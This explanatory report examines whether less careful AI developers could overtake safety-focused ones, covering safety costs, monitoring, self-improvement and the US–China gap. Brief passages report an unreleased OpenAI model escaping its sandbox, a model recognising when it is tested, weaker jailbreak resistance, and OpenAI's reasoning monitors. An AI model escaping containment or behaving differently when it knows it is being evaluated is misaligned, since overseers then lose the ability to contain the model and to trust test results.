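# Could unmonitored AI development overtake a safety-conscious leader, and what does that prospect do to safety testing?

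## What does it mean for a careful AI developer to be overtaken?

The AI industry calls the most capable systems at any given time "frontier AI". A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Each uses part of its time and computing power to check that its systems are safe, which slows it down. A rival that skips some of these checks can use that time and computing power to make its systems more capable, and may eventually overtake the more careful developer.

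Employees of frontier AI companies share this worry. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. How long a careful developer can wait depends on who is behind it and what it would lose by being passed.

### How developers make a frontier model

Work begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text and code until it predicts well what comes next. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

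Pretraining produces a base model, which further training makes useful. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project offers its best guess that OpenAI taught its models to reason by fine-tuning them on high-quality data and using reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can grade. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. The developer then tests the model, uses it internally and releases it to customers. In practice these stages overlap, since staff use and test early versions during training.

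Safety work can slow a developer at every stage. Around pretraining, developers mostly lose time by waiting. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits to pretraining progress and to cross them only after meeting a concrete safety-monitoring milestone, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A developer bound by such a limit might have to delay its next large run even if the chips were ready. During further training, developers use machines and researchers to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests when they could be making it a better programmer, and faults found late mean more of the same work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example from OpenAI's system card, the document on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI found that its two newest models resisted jailbreaks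 (tricks that get a model to break its rules) less well than before, and had to adjust what they refuse.

Testing takes staff, compute and weeks of time. Developers check whether a model is skilled at hacking, can help with biological and chemical weapons, or can speed up AI research itself. Testing is also getting harder. GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of the two models, showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A clean result from such a model is weaker evidence of safety, so testers need more realistic tests.

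A company that uses a model internally needs to monitor what the model does on the company's own systems. Outsiders can see the burden of these precautions most easily at release. Google tested Gemini 4 Carbon with the US government before release and then offered it to cyber defenders first, with wider access later, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

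A developer that delays a release loses customers, but its researchers can keep using the model in the meantime. Delaying internal use or the next training run slows the developer's progress.

### Leads, compute and self-improvement

The leader is the developer with the most capable system at a given time. Its lead over a rival is the gap between them, measured in months of progress at the leader's normal pace. Many writers use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" for the time, staff and computing power that a developer spends on safety instead of capability, which can also be measured in months. A leader that spends two months on testing loses two months of its lead if its rivals give up no time.

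Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on models. Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts measure their total compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, and a chip that is twice as fast counts as two.

AI developers can advance through better methods as well as more chips. This algorithmic progress lets them reach the same capability with less compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Speaking in a personal capacity, the employee said they think algorithmic progress makes up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If the employee is right, counting a rival's chips only partly shows how fast the rival is moving.

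In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress can speed itself up. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that this was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Pachocki credits AI with meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's 2026 models and warns that a cascade of AI-discovered breakthroughs could come as soon as 2027. Both men work for companies that gain from looking advanced, and outsiders can check little of this. But if they are even partly right, a lead measured in months is hard to interpret, because the leader makes more progress in a month each time the pace rises.

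### Who the rival might be

The most familiar rival is a company that works in the open, under the same laws as the leader, but with weaker safeguards. Outsiders can test its models on the day of release, compare their scores with those of other models, and read any safety documents it publishes. Some companies also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can download and examine it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best models with published weights had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

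Outsiders cannot see how a company divides its effort between capability and safety. METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and had planned to check how the company splits its compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached conclusions on it, according to a summary by Globaia. The worry about careless rivals depends on how much effort safety takes away from capability work, and that amount is not public even for a company that presents itself as careful.

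A foreign developer isn't subject to the laws of the leader's country. Its released models are as easy to test as anyone's, which is how Epoch AI can estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. But while the US government can order an American company to admit inspectors or delay a release, if Congress gives it the power, it can't order a Chinese company to do either. For information that testing doesn't reveal, it must rely on espionage or on what the company and the Chinese government choose to disclose.

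A covert project is an AI effort that its owners deliberately hide from other states, regulators or the parties to an agreement. It offers no product to test and appears in no ranking, so observers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as chips that nobody can locate, unexplained demand for electricity, researchers who stop publishing, and leaks. A company that keeps a new model to itself for a few months is secretive but not covert, because outsiders know that the company exists, that it is building something, and roughly what it owns.

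These rivals require different remedies. A law that binds every American developer deals with the careless commercial rival at home but not the foreign one. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others raised this objection on the day in September when the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Amodei had already conceded much of the point in his essay, where he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. An agreement with the foreign government would deal with developers who work openly there, but it would also create a reason to run a covert project. There is little reason to run one while everybody is free to build in the open.

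### What counts as overtaking

In the simplest sense, a rival overtakes the leader by releasing a better model, which happens often. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch's index of model capability for about a year from March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Google took first place in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro and lost it to OpenAI 23 days later. A company passed this way may lose customers, but it usually has another model coming.

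A rival can also have the better internal model while its public one looks ordinary. If AI does much of the research, the internal model matters more than the public ranking, because a company's researchers use its best system, whether or not it has been released. OpenAI gave a rare view of the difference in November 2026. Pachocki's post charts log-perplexity, which measures how badly a base model predicts a fixed sample of the company's code, so lower is better. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reads the chart as about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. On those readings, the unreleased model leads GPT-6.2 Astra, the best public model, by more than GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra.

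The measure covers only pretraining, so in thezvi's words it misses "at least half the picture". Other laboratories have not published their scores, and scores from different companies are hard to compare. A leader could therefore fall behind a rival's internal model and not find out until the rival released it.

The most serious case is a lead so large that nobody can undo it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources for one project to dominate the world if it chose to. He thought that whether any project gained one would depend largely on the speed of the transition. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, one project would probably finish before the next had begun, but if this took years or decades, several would be likely to advance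 side by side.

People who fear being overtaken care most about a rival gaining a decisive lead, because other kinds of overtaking are reversible. A developer that loses first place in October can win it back in December, and its safety work still has some value in the meantime. If the rival's lead were decisive, the developer could not catch up, and the less tested system would shape what followed.

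Recursive self-improvement might turn a small lead into a decisive one. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress, at the current rate, compressed into months. Suppose a developer is six months ahead when automated research makes its work ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the developer will have done five years of work at the old pace. This result depends entirely on the assumed tenfold speedup, and nobody has observed anything like it. The best public models also still fall short of ordinary professional standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six of them on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

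### Where the race stands in late 2026

Three companies released new flagship models within nine days of each other in November 2026, and which of them leads depends on the measure used. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, with GPT-5, from August 2025, fixed at 150. Parekh found the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at about 174 on 26 November. Gemini 4 Carbon led another composite index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, until Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, Google's models held the top three places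 in the week of 16 to 22 November, with a Meta model fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these standings in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) and cautioned that Arena records what users like and does not measure absolute ability.

A lead in benchmark points can be converted into time, but who leads depends on the skill being measured. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under four weeks. Earlier in the autumn, GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, a lead of about seven weeks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on programming tasks, and programming arguably matters more for automating AI research.

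The margins of error are wider than these gaps. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, ran from about 159 to 166, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the usual rate. The climb from 166 to 174 in one autumn would equal about seven months of progress at that rate. But Epoch revised its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so the two figures may not be comparable.

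The distances are easier to measure for developers behind the first group. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 154.3 in July 2026. Because models come out at intervals, scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to date such a score, using the nearest frontier model above it, the nearest below it, or a smooth line through the whole series. The nearest model above Muse Spark 1.1 dates from December 2025 and the nearest below from November, which puts Meta seven to eight months behind. Dividing the gap to the June record by Epoch's yearly rate also gives about seven months. Elon Musk's xAI scored almost the same as Meta in July. Meta has since released a stronger model, the one in fourth place on Arena.

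The best estimate for late November 2026 is that Anthropic and OpenAI were level and Google was close to them, though no public measure is precise enough to detect a gap of less than a few months. This estimate covers only released models. When METR examined Anthropic, it estimated a faster rate of progress than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

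## How could a developer that spends less on safety pass the leader?

A rival passes the leader if it moves faster for long enough to use up the lead. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, measured at its full speed, and spends a share f of its time on safety. In each calendar month it then makes 1 − f months of progress. The rival moves at r times the leader's full speed. The gap closes by r − (1 − f) months every month, so the rival draws level after

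L / (r − 1 + f) months.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, about the average American lead over Chinese models, and gives a fifth of its time to safety. A rival that matches the leader's full speed (r = 1) gains 0.2 months every month and catches up after 35 months. At r = 0.9 it needs 70 months. At r = 0.8 it never catches up, because the leader moves at the same speed while doing its safety work.

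The table gives the months until a rival makes up a seven-month lead.

| Leader's time spent on safety | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | never | never | 70 |
| 5% | never | never | 140 | 47 |
| 10% | never | never | 70 | 35 |
| 20% | never | 70 | 35 | 23 |
| 50% | 23 | 18 | 14 | 12 |

A rival with r = 1.1 takes almost six years to pass a leader that does no safety work. If the leader spends 20% of its time on safety, the rival passes it in about two years. The value of r already accounts for the rival's own safety spending, which lowers the rival's speed. If two equally able developers both spend a fifth of their time on safety, the gap between them never changes, so an equally able rival gains on the leader only to the extent that the leader spends more of its time on safety.

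Unlike a steady slowdown, a single pause shrinks the leader's lead only until the pause ends. Against an equally fast rival, a leader seven months ahead would still be one month ahead after three two-month pauses.

This is a simple illustration, not a forecast. It holds both developers' speeds fixed, whereas real developers gain and lose staff, chips and money. It also treats progress as a single quantity that grows smoothly, though real progress is uneven and has many dimensions. Finally, it leaves out copying and the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, either of which can change the answer completely.

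### How large is the safety cost?

Safety tests cost little compared with training a model. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the yearly budgets of two non-profits that test AI models at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. It allows $25 million for a big company to do the same work, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6. By those estimates, testing adds at most about a thousandth to the cost of training. If testing slowed the leader by the same fraction, an otherwise equally fast rival would need 7,000 months to make up a seven-month lead.

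Employees of AI companies told the same author that most of the burden would come from complexity and personnel instead. Waiting for the tests can also set a developer back far more than running them. If a leader delays one training run a year by two months while it checks its last model, an equally fast rival that starts seven months behind and never pauses would catch up in three and a half years.

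But a wait shortens the lead by this much only if the leader stops research in the meantime. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022 and released it about six months later. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during those months, and GPT-4 still topped Epoch's index for about a year, so the wait did not shorten OpenAI's lead by six months.

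Monitoring takes up resources more steadily. OpenAI's new system reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. If they can't clear the alert within 30 minutes, the run stops. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, this adds about 20% to a monitored model's compute use, but OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. The share may be large, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings.

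Needing a fifth more compute for monitoring would slow a developer by less than a fifth, because research also depends on researchers, and monitoring does not use up their time in the same proportion. If OpenAI monitored everything and its stock of chips stayed the same, capability work would get about 83% of the chips it had before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule from production economics to AI research. If a company divides its budget sensibly, a 1% change in one input changes total research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If compute accounts for the rest, OpenAI would lose roughly 11% of its research effort, and an otherwise equally fast rival would need about five years to make up seven months.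 This rough calculation probably overstates the slowdown, because it assumes that OpenAI monitors every chip it has.

There is less information about staff and about compute for safety research. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. They may not be the people who design new models, so research may have slowed much less than the figure suggests. He also said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" for GPT-6 Astra but gave no percentage. Heath (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

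Even a published percentage would need checking. OpenAI once promised 20% of its compute to research on controlling very capable AI, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the promise. Jan Leike, who resigned from the team that was meant to receive the compute, wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account. A careful developer's real f may therefore be lower than its announced f, which would mean that it loses less ground to its rivals than the announced f implies, but also does less safety work.

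Plausible values of f range from a thousandth, counting only the tests, to perhaps a tenth or a little more, counting monitoring and staff as well. Long halts to training would push it higher. OpenAI halted training in 2026, but it did so after a safety failure, and it is debatable whether the time lost in such a halt should be attributed to caution or to an earlier lack of it.

### Can safety work speed a developer up?

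Heath reported that OpenAI's frontier training stopped in August because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Better containment might have avoided the stop. A careless developer saves time on precautions but loses some of it when things go wrong, and the formula omits that loss.

If a rival skips safety work that would take 10% of its time, it saves 1.2 months a year. But if an accident halts its training for three months every second year, it loses an average of 1.5 months a year and would have moved faster with the precautions. Nobody knows how often such halts would happen or how long they would last. Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". IFP, an American think tank, argues in a report on automated AI research that dealing with the risks may be necessary to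 sustain rapid progress.

Good checking can also save work directly. OpenAI used one of its models to improve the design of its own chip, Jalapeño. A month before a deadline, the engineers had to choose between studying the model's changes and asking for more. Brockman explained that they could ask for more because they had written the design in a form that let them verify that the changes were correct. When they read the changes afterwards, they found improvements from their own list that they would never have got to. Without that kind of verification, a developer would have had to spend the month reading the changes or ask for more without knowing whether the existing ones were correct.

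The argument also has a commercial version. Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, and to make AI companies compete on safety. A business has good reason to pay more for a model that doesn't cheat on its task or exceed its permissions. Anthropic's place near the top of the rankings shows that a company that presents itself as careful can keep up, but it is much weaker evidence that care is the reason.

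The argument works best for faults that would hurt the developer itself. A model that breaks out of its test environment wastes the developer's time, and a model that makes things up loses customers. But tests for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon protect people outside the company. A rival that skips them loses nothing until somebody misuses the model, and may lose nothing even then if nobody can trace the weapon to the model. A covert project would face even less pressure to test, since it has no customers to lose.

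OpenAI also chose to stop training. A company less concerned about safety could have fixed the flaw and resumed training within days. OpenAI says the new reviews and evidence it now requires "slow the pace of model releases". Some safety work recovers its cost, so f is smaller than a developer's gross spending on safety would suggest, though it seems unlikely to be zero.

### Why copying closes a gap but doesn't carry a rival past

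Followers often move fast because they can build on the leader's work. They can train on the leader's outputs or steal its secrets, but much of the help comes from ordinary sources. AI Futures Project points out that a rival can learn a lot by talking to a model and reading the documents and papers published about it. Companies also hire away each other's top researchers and question them about technical secrets. Knowing which approaches worked helps a follower avoid some dead ends.

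All of this help shrinks as a rival catches up with the leader, because there is less left to copy. Once the rival draws level, it has nothing left to copy and slows to the pace it can manage alone.

Suppose the leader moves at 0.8 of its full speed after safety work, while the rival moves at 0.5 unaided and gains another 0.1 from copying for every month it is behind. When the rival is seven months behind, it moves at 1.2 and closes the gap by 0.4 months every month. Using that speed as r in the formula would predict overtaking in about 18 months. But the rival gains less from copying as it gets closer. At three months behind, its speed is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the same as the leader's, so the gap stays at three months.

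A rival that is catching up quickly isn't necessarily about to pass the leader. That depends on how fast the rival can advance without copying the leader, which nobody observes directly while there is still something to copy. The best evidence of that speed would be original work, such as a method the leader did not have, or a model that is ahead in some area and stays there.

Copying also changes what happens when the leader slows down. If the leader in the example drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the rival closes to one month behind and then also moves at 0.6. *America First*, a commentary on the American debate about pacing, raises the possibility that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models alone might slow progress everywhere, even without a treaty. In the example, this works only while the leader stays above 0.5, the rival's unaided speed, because the rival would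 overtake a slower leader.

Copying can also help a rival pass the leader indirectly, by speeding up the rival's own research. The rival can fund original research with the money it saves by not having to rediscover old methods. A researcher hired from the leader brings knowledge of what has worked and judgement about what to try next. If AI systems do much of the research, a copy of the leader's model is itself a research workforce. The rival would still have that workforce after catching up, and its speed from then on would depend largely on how many chips it had to run the model.

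### What AI-driven research does to the price of a delay

If AI makes a developer's research m times faster, a two-month delay loses the developer 2m months of progress at the old pace. With m = 4, that is eight months.

How much of its lead the leader loses by waiting two months depends on the rival's speed during the delay. If only the leader has the fourfold speed-up, the rival makes two months of progress, and a seven-month lead shrinks to five. The leader is still ahead, though it has given up a chance to pull much further ahead. If both developers have the speed-up, the rival makes eight months' worth of progress in the same time and passes the leader. At that pace, a rival can close a seven-month gap in less than two calendar months.

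In the more extreme case, the speed-up grows as the models improve, so whoever is ahead also accelerates first. Cunningham and colleagues warn that fairly small differences in technical skill could then lead to large gaps between developers. A leader that paused at the start of this process could lose far more of its lead than the length of the pause. How much a delay sets the leader back therefore depends heavily on whether the process has started.

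Cunningham and colleagues, all economists, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better algorithms. If the product is above one, progress accelerates by itself.

They set the first quantity at one, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they find that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds around 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To cross the threshold, each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15% (one divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7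 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain looks smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer is very likely too high, which would make the true figure lower, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

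The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year across the whole development process. Another estimate listed in the paper is tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. But research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

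An acceleration might stall, for good reasons. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, note that several prominent researchers see AI agents picking only the low-hanging fruit, and they compare an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Some easy improvements run out quickly. If software already uses half of what a chip can do, its efficiency can at most double. New methods also need chips to test them, and some help only in training runs larger than anyone can yet afford. A leader could then face a few months in which delay is very damaging, before progress returns to roughly its old pace.

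The companies' own measures show AI doing much more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that Anthropic's merged lines of code per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change behind such numbers, from chatbots that supplied short snippets to agents that write and edit whole files. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at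 least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

These numbers mostly measure activity. Eight times as many lines of code may not mean eight times as much progress, and a large bill for agents mainly shows that researchers find them worth the money. The evidence on progress conflicts. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Epoch's top score rose sharply in the autumn, but Epoch changed its statistical method, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

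A leader can't wait until progress visibly accelerates to start worrying about being overtaken. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. When the number is above one, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original, and when it is below one, the effect dies away. In the model, a developer can cross that threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be very fast below it, for instance because of more chips. A leader therefore can't tell from a steady trend or a steep one how much ground it would lose from a delay a year from now.

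According to independent measurements up to August, m was close to one relative to the trend of the previous two years. At that rate, a two-month delay would have set the leader back by little more than two months, so a leader seven months ahead could have delayed and stayed ahead. If Amodei is right that progress has been drastically faster since the summer, the same delay would already set the leader back further. The setback would grow as the loop strengthened, which is an argument for taking short delays early.

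The benefit of a delay has also grown. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that delayed in 2023 would have lost the least by waiting, but it would also have gained very little.

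AI may also speed up the safety work done during a delay. If it makes both safety and capability research m times faster, a two-month delay forgoes 2m months of capability progress but also allows 2m months of safety work, measured at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, but it is often hard to tell whether a safety method has worked. Some early evidence suggests that agents can still help. According to IFP, Anthropic's models improved performance on one open problem in AI safety by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers managed 23% in a similar time.

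## Would Chinese developers overtake if American ones slowed down?

Opponents of slowing down often assume that Chinese developers would keep their pace and eventually take the lead. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published the fullest public attempt to test this assumption. Its author concludes that the United States could slow down on its own and probably stay ahead, because Chinese developers gain so much from American progress that they would slow down too. The argument depends on how far behind Chinese models are today and how far behind they would be without American progress to learn from.

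### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI measures the gap by how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. By that measure, the Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four months to 14.

Any single comparison of scores gives only a rough estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152.0. That difference equals about six months of progress at the usual rate, but Epoch's uncertainty interval for the DeepSeek score alone was nearly as wide as the difference.

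Averaging over three years evens out some of this noise, but not errors that affect every reading. Epoch dates models by public release. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. To correct for this, the ChinaTalk author adds two months to the American lead, based on a personal estimate.

Chinese models may also do better on public benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese labs may be teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to.

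The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. CFR reported that DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI, a testing centre within the US government, put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. The Decoder reported that CAISI found DeepSeek close to the top American models in maths but much further behind in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. DeepSeek and the US government each have an interest in their own estimate, but Tveit Ihle's results with secret questions suggest that the larger one is closer to the truth.

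Some of the smaller reported gaps are differences in scores rather than time. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. Converting that figure into a length of time requires knowing how fast scores rise. On Epoch's index, a gap of only about 5% in December 2025 corresponded to half a year.

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four months includes developers from every country and covers only the period since January 2026. Epoch also found those models eight points behind on average, a gap that would take about seven months to close at the usual rate of progress. Both figures can be right if the leading models gained their last eight points unusually fast. On cybersecurity alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese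 company Z.ai, performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The gap may have started to widen in the autumn. In late November the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate of nine months for the gap if copying American models becomes harder.

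### What would the gap be without American help?

An Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate, summarised by ChinaTalk, puts the compute of the top American labs at about 16 times that of the top Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP concluded that this advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months.

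Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If one side has R times as much compute as the other, its lead should be roughly

3.25 × log₂(R) months.

Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind, rather than 13. IFP estimates that distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, accounts for the difference. On the same scale, 6.5 months is two doublings, so distillation would help Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips, the comparison made in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

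It is uncertain how many months of lead a compute advantage provides. Algorithms improved over the same years as chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the past progress came from compute. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, whereas IFP's figures imply about 11 months. The 16-fold ratio may also overstate the American advantage in research compute, because American companies have far more customers and use many of their chips to serve them.

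The evidence for the 6.5 months is even weaker. IFP calibrated it partly against DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment of this kind, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. DeepSeek had unlimited access to the model it was copying, and the small model had a lot of room to improve. A Chinese frontier lab copying Claude has neither advantage, so the result may not carry over.

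Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives almost exactly the gap that Epoch measures. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because IFP would have reached the same answer if it had overestimated both the compute advantage and the effect of distillation by three months. However, Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, gave a similar proportion, telling the same publication that the gap could almost double without distillation.

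ChinaTalk itself estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American developers closely. These headline figures leave out the two months for unreleased models, which would bring the gap to about nine months today and perhaps 15 if Chinese developers couldn't follow closely.

Other writers think this overstates the role of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a good start in learning to reason but is not the main driver of Chinese progress. Brookings points to real innovations in Chinese papers and technical reports. Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's architecture. If these accounts are right, Chinese developers would lose less from an American slowdown than ChinaTalk expects.

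### How do Chinese developers follow American ones?

A developer that wants to distil Claude first needs access, often through false accounts or resellers. It then sends the model large numbers of tasks in an area it wants to improve, such as programming, and records the answers along with any visible reasoning. The developer can discard failed answers when a computer can check them, for instance by running tests on code. Finally, it trains its own model to reproduce the remaining responses, and can improve the model further with reinforcement learning.

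A developer that distils a leading model, meaning it trains on that model's answers, avoids the many attempts at finding good answers that take up most of the compute in reinforcement learning. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that training after pretraining, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. The more compute the leaders use at this stage, the more a follower can save by copying the results. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, adds that the copied answers are generated in American data centres, which leaves the follower's own chips free, and that once one Chinese company has distilled an American model, others can distil from that company's model.

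Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* predicts that distillation will give the biggest boost to developers without a full training pipeline of their own. Distillation can't replace the large pretraining runs behind a new flagship model, and those runs require chips.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, because distillation is only one of the ways followers benefit. American labs pay a premium for new datasets and training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, but sellers often offer the same material more widely and far more cheaply months later. Spies can also steal research secrets or a model's weights. Stolen weights would close the gap to that model at once, whereas distillation recovers only part of its ability.

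Followers also learn just from knowing that something works. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies also released reasoning models after OpenAI released its first.

Chinese companies cannot import Nvidia's best chips, but they have been able to rent them in other countries. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that rented access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and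 smuggled chips another fifth.

### Are the new barriers working?

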